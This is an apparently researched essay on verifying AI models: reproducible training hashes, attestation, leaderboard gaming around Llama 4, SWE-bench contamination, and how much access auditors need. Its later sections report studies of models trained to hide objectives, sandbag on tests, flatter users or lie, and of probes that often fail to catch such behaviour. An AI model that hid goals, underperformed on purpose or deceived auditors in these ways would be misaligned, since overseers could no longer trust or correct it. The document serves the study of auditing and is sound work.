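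Making training exactly repeatable also slows it down. On all 48 chips, Gensyn's software ran about five times slower than a well-optimised standard version, even without hashing. Calculating the hashes added about six seconds to each step, or 21 percent of the total time. The run took 29.5 days, and the team could train OPEN-1B on only a tenth as much data as the model's closest comparison, OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 percent across a set of tests, compared with 31.9 percent for OLMo.

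A better implementation could reduce this slowdown, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing time. But a company competing to release the best model has little reason to accept even a twofold slowdown. It would also have to publish its training data, which the leading developers have resisted far more than publishing test results.

### What a matching hash proves

If auditors have replayed every step with software they trust, they know that this data and this code produced these weights. That is far more than a training-data summary or open weights can establish. Someone who wanted to know whether OPEN-1B had learned from their blog could search the dataset for its text. Training ended with about 11 percent of the dataset unused, but the seed fixes the order of the data, so they could also work out whether the model was trained on that page, and at which step. If a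 thorough search found nothing, that would be good evidence that the blog was not in the training data.

The replay can't show that Gensyn had a right to use the blog. Donaghy and colleagues describe their four sources as permissively licensed, but about 80 percent of the tokens come from web pages, and the licence on a collection does not prove that every page's author agreed to its use. A court would have to decide this, but the parties would not need to argue about what the dataset contained.

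A matching hash is no evidence that the model is safe either. If an attacker had put harmful text on a web page that ended up in the dataset, the replay would reproduce the harm perfectly, and it would reproduce honest mistakes too. During development, the team found that a software error was setting some gradients to zero. It noticed the error because the gradients elsewhere kept growing, not because a hash failed to match. Someone could know every document in the data and still not know what the model learned from them, and the only practical way to find out is to test the model. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the audit lets people be certain which biases may be present.

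Verifying the record also doesn't make it easier to understand. An auditor could replay step 40,000, confirm that two strings of characters match, and learn nothing about whether the model gives good medical advice. The full record consists of 332 million documents, the code and tens of thousands of hashes. It would not help the analysts who read a model's card and struggled to say what the model did. They would need a short, clear description, which specialists could then check against the record.

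### Which model is answering?

A replay provides no evidence about a company's live service. Someone who runs DeepSeek's model at home can compare the files' hash with the published one, but most people use the company's app or another firm's server, where they can't check the files. A host might save money by running a smaller or compressed model under the same name. Some customers may not know they are using a DeepSeek model, since the House committee found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track.

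A customer with the weights can send the same questions to the host and to a local copy, then compare the answers. But language models usually pick each word partly at random, and rounding differences can change an answer even without randomness. The customer therefore has to compare many answers statistically, and may miss a small change or a substitution that affects only some requests. If the host used reproducible arithmetic like Gensyn's and disclosed the random seed, the customer could reproduce any answer exactly, and a single different word would show that something had changed.

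None of this helps with a model whose weights are secret, such as the hypothetical company's loan scorer. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it lets someone prove a statement about a secret without revealing it. The company would first publish a hash of its weights. For each application, it would then supply the score and a proof that a public program, using weights with this hash, produces exactly that score for the application. The applicant could check the proof. If an outside firm had tested weights with the same hash, the applicant would also know that the tested version had produced the score.

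However, producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the score, and the amount grows with the number of calculations. A proof would be realistic for a small loan-scoring model. OPEN-1B needs about three billion calculations to produce one token, and its training took roughly 3 × 10²¹. Even that is only about 1/3,000 of the level at which the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore suit small models and individual answers much better than the training of large models.

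Hardware attestation needs less computation because the chip runs the model in the usual way. The chip calculates a hash of the software and model it loads, and signs the hash with a secret key from its manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the tested version. Model size matters much less, but the outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, point out that researchers have found weaknesses in two of Intel's secure-computing technologies, and that such schemes add costs and tie users to particular hardware.

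With their own system, outsiders must instead trust a neutral platform. A developer uploads the data, an untrained model and the settings. The platform trains the model, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that this adds very little computing time, but developers can't run their own code, and the prototype handles only fairly simple models for tables and images. The system might suit the loan scorer, which learns from tables, but the signed record covers only training, so the bank would still need another way to show which model it runs.

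*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check much larger systems, which use thousands of chips for months. Some of the security features that attestation needs are already common in AI chips. But Baker and colleagues think that determined states could probably get round these features until researchers solve several technical problems, and that owners may have to replace insecure chips.

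Even perfect attestation of one server would not show that a company had no others. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and suggest comparing a data centre's declared work with its power use or giving whistleblowers a safe way to report hidden activity. The loan applicant has a simpler option if the bank must attach a signed attestation to every decision. The bank could still run an untested model on another server, but that model's decisions would lack a valid signature, and the applicant could challenge them.

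## Published evaluation results: the Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025, Meta advertised a new Llama 4 model with a score that a different version of the model had earned. The score came from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena), a website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a rating for each model. Outsiders could expose the difference by testing the released version, whose weights were public.

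Meta's announcement of 5 April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd*, promoted Llama 4 Maverick "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", the second-highest rating on the leaderboard. The statement was true, but a reader who missed the significance of "experimental" would think the rating belonged to the model available for download.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), several testers found that Maverick did much worse elsewhere than on LMArena, even with the system prompt (the standing instructions to a model) that Meta recommended. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, including the questions, answers and votes. The experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena corrected for length and formatting, that version fell from second place to fifth,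 so presentation explained some of its success.

LMArena also added the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April. That rank makes Maverick look worse than it was, because the differences between ratings were often tiny and some older models ranked above popular newer ones. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the model 15th of 101 at its release.

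Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that the one on the leaderboard was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. LMArena replied that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed the models' uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their set-ups.

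In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account fits what Meta had disclosed about LMArena. Outsiders can rerun the other benchmarks on the released weights, but if their scores differ from Meta's, they can't easily tell whether Meta used a different version of the model or just different settings.

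### What a recheck requires

To repeat a published score, an outsider needs much more than the name of the model and the test.

| What the outsider needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The score belongs to another version, as with Maverick |
| Prompts, including the system prompt | The model gets different instructions |
| Tools and the software around the model | The same model solves more or fewer tasks |
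| Sampling settings, such as temperature (how random the choice of words is) and maximum length | Answers vary, or stop before the model has finished |
| Scoring rule | The marker rejects correct answers, or accepts wrong ones |
| Individual outputs | Nobody can see which answers earned the points |
| Evidence that the test items were not in the training data | The model remembers answers instead of working them out |

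The scoring rule can greatly affect a model's score. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, at first gave Meta's smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, 36 points on its index. It then began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", and Scout's score rose to 43. Maverick, the larger model, gained only one point, so the new rule also changed how the two models compared.

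Independent testers often have to change the test as well. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* covers a set of 500 programming tasks, but Epoch uses only the 484 it has validated on its own computers. In February 2026 it also made major improvements to its scaffold, the software through which a model works on the tasks. Epoch's score could therefore differ from a developer's because of the tasks or the scaffold, even if both tested the same model.

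### Chance and selection

Even a perfect repeat of the method would not give exactly the same score on a new set of similar questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80 percent on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 76.5 to 83.5 percent. If a rival scores 82 percent on another 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, which is larger than the rival's two-point lead. Two equally good models would score at least two points apart more than 40 percent of the time.

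If both models answer the same questions, their individual outputs can make the comparison more precise. Suppose the models differ on just 14 questions, with the leader right on 12 and the other model right on 2. The lead is still two points, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1 percent of the time. If they differ on 50 questions and the leader is right on 30, the totals are the same, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 20 percent of the time.

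A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score can gain a lead by chance alone. Suppose it has 27 versions, each of which would answer 80 percent of a certain kind of question correctly, and tests each version on a fresh set of 500 such questions. The best score will be about two standard errors above the average, or 83.6 percent. The developer could truthfully publish that score, but the version that earned it would average 80 percent on new questions.

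Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the image leaderboard. They collected about 5,800 battles (LMArena's term for its comparisons) and recorded the anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity. They found ten private variants from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

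*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of how much a developer gains by choosing which rating to publish. Two identical copies of a Cohere model were entered without LMArena's knowledge. One was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that may publish the higher of two ratings still benefits from the noise.

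Singh and colleagues disagree widely with LMArena about how much testing multiple variants raises a developer's score. They give inconsistent figures for their simulation: a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed between variants.

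A rough calculation gives a figure much closer to LMArena's. On the usual rating scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its battles. For a model that wins about half of *n* battles, the standard error of its rating is then roughly 347/√n points, or 6 points after 3,000 votes and 11 after 1,000. The best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14 points by chance with 3,000 votes each, and the best of 27 would gain about 22 with 1,000 votes each. A gain of 22 points means only three extra wins in a hundred battles, but it could still move a model past several rivals.

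LMArena also points out that variants really do differ, and that a benchmark is partly meant to help developers find the best one. The Decoder quotes LMArena's argument that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is a good defence when the developer releases the winning variant, but Meta released a different one. Users also lose out if the winner is better only at pleasing voters, for instance with emoticons.

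Private tests give developers data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When the researchers added such data to a model's training, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6 percent correlation between the ArenaHard and LMArena rankings, but that doesn't establish that a model trained for one would gain as much on the other.

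### What Arena has changed

Arena still lets developers test several variants and see the results in private. But according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 it has marked a rating as "preliminary" if some of the votes came from anonymous tests before release. The mark stays until the released model has enough new votes. This is a good remedy for lucky scores, because the new votes reduce the effect of luck.

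Arena has also tried to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a rating before public launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. When a model's weights are secret, Arena still relies on the developer's word for this confirmation. An earlier version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let developers choose a system prompt for the test, but the newer text doesn't mention this.

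Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit each developer to a set number of variants at a time, such as three. The policy does neither, so readers can't tell whether a high rating belongs to the only variant tested or the best of 27. Arena now lists the models it has retired and publishes its ranking code and part of its data. Outsiders can use these to check its calculations, but they can't check the votes it keeps private.

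*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Because Arena both ranks models and sells evaluations, it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers. This makes the publication of private scores more valuable to outsiders and perhaps less likely.

### Questions the model has already seen

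Contamination occurs when test items end up in a model's training data. The model can then score higher without being any better at the skill being tested. Partly for this reason, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known programming benchmark, on 23 February 2026.

Each SWE-bench task gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the code it writes. OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed fair. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one task, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description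 never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail.

About 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the full set, are flawed. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent, so further gains might come from memory more than skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes that it needed to pass the hidden tests.

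OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorised. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. This is strong evidence of contamination, and it is more credible because OpenAI was criticising its own benchmark and one of its own models. It doesn't show how many points any model gained from contamination.

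OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same method found fewer and milder cases. No model recited a complete fix. As with the illustrator's drawing, this does not prove that the fixes were absent from the training data.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. A second score would have been useful here. If a model did well on all 500 tasks but much worse once the 82 flawed ones were removed, readers would have reason to suspect that it had memorized answers.

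### Evaluation Cards and independent reruns

Few published scores can be traced as fully as the Llama 4 leaderboard entry. *Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, describes a system that combines benchmark descriptions, records of test runs and facts about models from several public sources. For each result, the system shows whether the settings needed for a rerun are missing, how fully the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other reports differ. It also identifies the exact part of the benchmark and the scoring rule behind each score, because two results labelled "MATH" may come from different sets of questions.

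The team examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6 percent and the temperature from 93.9 percent. For tests of agents, the evaluation's plan and limits were always missing. Some of these details may exist in papers or code that the system did not collect. But the requirements were lenient, since they did not cover the hardware or the random seed.

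The team had reports from both developers and outsiders for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outsiders' reports included an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings, and the developers' included none. Anyone checking a developer's score usually has to guess how the developer ran the test, even when the model comes with a long system card.

Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of the pairs in the full collection, so those scores had nothing to be compared with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 groups, or 52 percent. Chance alone probably can't explain this, because two runs of 500 questions with scores around 80 percent would differ by five points or more only about 5 percent of the time, though short tests vary more.

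The 52 percent figure is better evidence that a score is hard to interpret without its settings than that developers exaggerate. The organisations often used different settings, and the team did not rerun the tests under identical conditions. An exact rerun can closely match the published score, as when CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced its score on GPQA-Diamond. People may also be more likely to retest a model whose score looks odd, so the figure does not mean that half of all published scores are wrong.

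### Reasons to withhold the test

Developers have a good reason not to publish everything on the list, since published questions can contaminate the next model's training data. OpenAI recommends password protection and "canary strings", distinctive markers that help developers filter test items out of their training data. It also wants more tests that experts write in private. But outsiders can't check a private test for flaws like the missing function name, and OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to find such flaws in a public one.

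A developer could reduce the conflict by giving the hidden questions to an independent tester, who would run them and publish only the score. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions immediately, and the questions themselves when it retires the test. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had changed the questions, and grade the old outputs themselves.

The risk of misuse is a stronger reason for secrecy, and it remains after a test is no longer used. A developer can reasonably share questions and answers about biological weapons only with vetted testers.

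A developer could publish the exact version of the model, the temperature, the maximum answer length and the number of variants it tried without helping a model memorise the questions or helping anyone make a weapon.

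## How much access an audit needs: controlled experiments

An outsider chooses the tests in an audit, unlike those behind a developer's published scores, but the developer usually decides how much of the system the outsider can see. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes who typically has what access in an investigation. The model's owner has white-box access, a business that runs someone else's model can see its own logs and prompts, and an outside regulator can see only inputs and outputs.

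Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a system's inputs and outputs. They want auditors to have white-box access as well as "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Their main objection to black-box audits is that a system has far more possible inputs than anyone can try. The auditor has to guess which ones matter, and can easily miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. Someone with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

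They give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only compare its answers to conservatives and liberals. With white-box access, the auditor can also record the model's activations (the numbers its layers pass on) and train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do this, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. That would be stronger evidence than any number of harmless examples, provided the classifier would have found the information if the activations contained it.

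In her mathbabe post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits of algorithms, rejects all five of the limitations that Casper and colleagues list. She thinks an audit should decide whether a system is harming people, and that the engineers who will fix it should find the cause. She also doesn't have to guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how the system treated real people. Her reply is strong for a loan scorer with years of past decisions, but much weaker for a model that nobody has used yet or a harm too rare to appear in the records.

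*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the middle position that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, and that the open question is when an auditor needs more. Researchers can study this question by experiment if they already know what the auditor should find.

### The auditing game

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers. They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Teams who did not know the objective then audited the model to find it.

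*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send queries.

The game doesn't show whether the winners succeeded because they had the model's weights or because they had its training data, although it is often cited as evidence for white-box access. The Google DeepMind paper says that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, so a team with only the weights might have failed too. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the query-only team.

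Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* acknowledges other limits of the design. People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, they differ in skill, and recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is almost impossible. Flaws that researchers plant may also differ from those that arise by accident.

Anthropic therefore had an AI agent play the same game many times. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of its attempts, and in 42 percent when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. Extra computing power roughly tripled the success rate without more access to the model. The agent depended on searching the training data and on interpretability tools, which translate activations into recognisable concepts. These results may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent.

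Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a successful audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. It classified only one model correctly with access to the internals, and two when it could also train the models. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. However, this was a single team, and its opponents had built the models to fool it.

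Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools were all black-box and raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. Each used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts, so here too computing power provided some of the benefit that people expect from access.

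The white-box tools improved the investigator's results on some models and worsened them on others. With one tool, which altered a model's activations to make it more honest, the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. The altered models often produced false confessions, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them.

This result counts against Casper and colleagues' argument but doesn't refute it. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often used its tools badly, so a skilled person might have learned more from the internals. Some of the "black-box" tools also do things a chatbot's customers can't, such as making the model write the user's next message. That tool exposed models that gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, because in the messages they wrote, the user often claimed to work at Anthropic.

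### Varying three resources at once

The teams in the auditing game differed in skill as well as in access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, avoid this problem by replacing the human auditor with a probe, a neural network trained to do one audit task. They can then change the probe's access, amount of data or size while keeping everything else the same.

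The lowest level of access is the model's output. The next adds its numerical confidence in that output. Further levels add the hidden layers, where the model does its intermediate calculations, from the one nearest the output back towards the input. For every combination of access, data and probe size, Goyal and colleagues trained a probe on examples with known answers and tested it on new examples. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

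The researchers then drew curves through the combinations of access and number of queries that performed equally well. If a curve runs from high access with few queries to low access with many queries, more of one can make up for less of the other. If no such curve exists, allowing more queries cannot make up for a company's refusal to give access.

| Task for the probe | Models audited | Data | Measure |
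|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Mean absolute error |
| Detect an answer that belongs to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | AUROC |
| Detect a lie | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | AUROC |

The meaning of "data" varies somewhat between rows. In the first task the queries are the evidence itself, while in the other two they are examples for training the probe to recognize cheating or lying.

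### Fairness gaps

Each small classifier gives a yes or no, like a bank deciding on a loan. The fairness gap is the difference between the share of one group that gets a yes and the share of the other. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe's estimates by their mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |estimated gap − true gap|

An MAE of 0.05 means that the estimates were off by five percentage points on average, in either direction.

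More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information and the auditor mainly needs to collect enough of them.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the bank in the loan example approves half of all applicants, and an auditor submits *n* applications from men and *n* from women. If *p* is the approval rate, the standard error of the gap is

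SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)/n) = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 applications per group, the standard error is √(0.5/50), or 0.10. If the auditor finds that women's approval rate is 10 points lower, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 30 points lower to 10 points higher, so the result is compatible with no gap. With 5,000 per group, the standard error is 0.01, and the interval for the same finding runs from about 12 to 8 points lower. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of 5 points, the auditor would need about 1,570 applications per group.

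Having the weights would not remove this error. The auditor could run as many applications as they liked without asking the company, but would still need thousands of realistic ones.

Larger probes also did better, reducing the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but this is weak evidence of how much computing power a real auditor needs. The probe had to learn from examples how to estimate a gap, while a person who knows the formula needs only a calculator. Some of the smallest probes also had to compress thousands of numbers into layers just one or two neurons wide.

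A tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many queries, which is a problem if the company charges for queries or limits them. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) offers a theoretical way to share the work. If *g* is the margin of error the auditor will accept, the auditor still has to collect a sample that grows in proportion to 1/*g*². But the model's owner evaluates the sample, and the number of records the auditor rechecks grows only in proportion to 1/*g*, so a tenfold gain in precision means rechecking ten times as many records instead of a hundred. If the auditor can also choose the random numbers that a generator turns into test records, the sample they need also grows only in proportion to 1/*g*. Either way, the company has to cooperate with the procedure, though the auditor doesn't have to trust its answers.

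The loan company made a different claim on its website, that men and women with the same finances get the same score. A bank could treat every woman exactly like a man with the same finances and still approve fewer women, because women in its area earn less. An auditor who measured only the approval gap could therefore wrongly accuse the company of making a false claim. The auditor could test the claim with paired applications instead.

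### Substituted answers

All of this assumes the answers are genuine. A company that expects an audit could recognise the auditor's queries and answer some dishonestly, for instance by returning the decision for a similar man when the auditor submits a woman's application. Goyal and colleagues simulated this by reporting a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. They chose substitutes that were close to the original input but received the opposite decision with similar confidence.

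They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The probe gives each response a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect probe gets 1, and guessing gets 0.50.

When the probe received only the classifier's decision, its AUROC was about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries it had learned from. Almost any application could be rejected, so an auditor who sees only "rejected" can't tell that it is wrong without knowing what this particular model should have output.

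Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the AUROC rose by 0.08 when the probe also saw the classifier's confidence, by 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by 0.05 with the first. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and so retains the most information about which application the model received. Together, these gains bring the average AUROC to only about 0.69. That average includes probes with a single query per model, which did little better than guessing, and performance stopped improving much after about 100 queries.

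These figures depend on how carefully the company cheats. In a variant of the experiment, Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest input with the opposite decision, regardless of confidence. Those substitutes tended to be borderline cases, and the probe could detect them almost perfectly from the confidence alone. A company might also invent the hidden layers as well as the answer. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder because the many fake layers would have to fit together, but they did not test it.

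An auditor who holds the weights doesn't need a probe for this task. They can run the application through their own copy and check whether the answer matches, as customers of a company that hosts DeepSeek's models can. The hard part is then confirming that their copy is the model in use.

### Lies in language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training examples, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. The probe's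 input includes the question and the reply but not the instructions.

The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe can see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

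A probe given one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of a probe given word probabilities and 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers. Many companies do not give their customers word probabilities, and with the text alone, 3,000 transcripts got the probe only to 0.86. Adding the other five layers helped little, so an auditor who negotiated for one hidden layer would get most of the benefit. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

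Mistral's model was an exception, because more data made up for less access. The AUROC was 0.85 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.88 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers.

Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 might wrongly flag 5 percent of honest replies while catching 95 percent of lies. If only one reply in 1,000 were a lie, fewer than 2 percent of the flagged replies would be lies, and an auditor would have to sort through the false alarms to find them.

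The larger problem is that the probes had not learned to detect lying in general. Goyal and colleagues tested them, without retraining, on other kinds of lie. In one, a user states a harmful intention and asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model falsely denies it. In another, the model picks a different multiple-choice option than it normally would. In a third, it describes its character as the opposite of what it usually says. With 3,000 transcripts and all the hidden layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds.

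The results behind the averages varied widely. Qwen's probe scored 0.87 on false denials of knowledge, while Llama's and Mistral's scored 0.49 and 0.47 on the multiple-choice lies, no better than guessing. Llama's probe did better on those lies with just the text and word probabilities (0.57) than with all the hidden layers. On average, adding transcripts of the familiar lie made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse on the new kinds.

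Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive. Only the model received that instruction, but the instruction could have left traces in the model's hidden layers. A model that lies for some other reason would not show those traces. This possibility also weakens the argument about the politically pandering chatbot. If an auditor's classifier finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the classifier may have learned the wrong signs.

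### Why the answer depends on the claim

The three tasks differ in where the evidence is. A fairness gap is in the outputs, so an auditor who trusts the outputs can measure it as precisely as the number of queries allows. A substituted answer looks like a genuine one, so the evidence has to come from something other than the outputs. The wording of a reply gives some clues that it is a lie, and the model's hidden layers give more.

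This affects what a company can offer in a negotiation. If it refuses to show hidden layers because they might reveal trade secrets, an auditor who is checking approval rates can reasonably accept more queries instead. An auditor who suspects the company of doctoring its answers should not accept that trade, because more queries would produce more doctored answers. Goyal and colleagues recommend that regulations specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, rather than one level of access for every audit.

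Companies have good reason to resist giving auditors access, since researchers have used even black-box access to work out details of a model's design and extract training data. Casper and colleagues think safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that companies already accept from ordinary practices. Auditors could run white-box tests on the company's servers through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. They could also work on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts can also penalize leaks.

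The first option works well if the auditor worries about hidden faults and trusts the company to run the tests honestly. It works less well against substituted answers, because the company's servers would supply both the answer and the activations meant to confirm it. An auditor on the premises has a better chance of seeing which files the servers load, though this depends on the terms of the visit.

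The experiment by Goyal and colleagues did not include the evidence needed for claims about origin and process. Its highest level of access included the hidden layers but not the weights, training data or internal documents. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the teams that won the auditing game succeeded because they had access to the weights or to the data.

### From small models to frontier systems

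The classifiers in the first two tasks take five numbers as input and have fewer than 900 weights each. The fairness gap result should carry over to any model that gives yes-or-no decisions, because its statistics apply to a system of any size. The result for substituted answers is much less certain to carry over. A paragraph from a language model contains far more information than a yes or no, so an auditor might notice that a substituted paragraph does not fit the question. However, a company with a capable model could have it write a plausible substitute.

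The four language models in the third task are large enough to be useful products, but they differ so much that predictions about a fifth would be risky. In one comparison, the text alone gave an AUROC of 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. An access rule based on Gemma would have given an auditor of Mistral's model too little access. Most of the lies were also short replies to short questions. Leading systems now work for hours as agents, and a misleading report at the end of such a task may look nothing like a false statement about Bishkek. A frontier model might also recognise the audit and behave differently, and none of the three tasks tested for this.

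The probes were trained on data that a real auditor would lack. Those estimating fairness gaps were trained on 1,155 similar classifiers whose gaps Goyal and colleagues had already measured, and those detecting lies were trained on labelled lies from the model under test. Nobody has labelled examples of unprompted lies from a model released last week, and the probes' poor results on new kinds of lie suggest that examples from other situations are a weak substitute.

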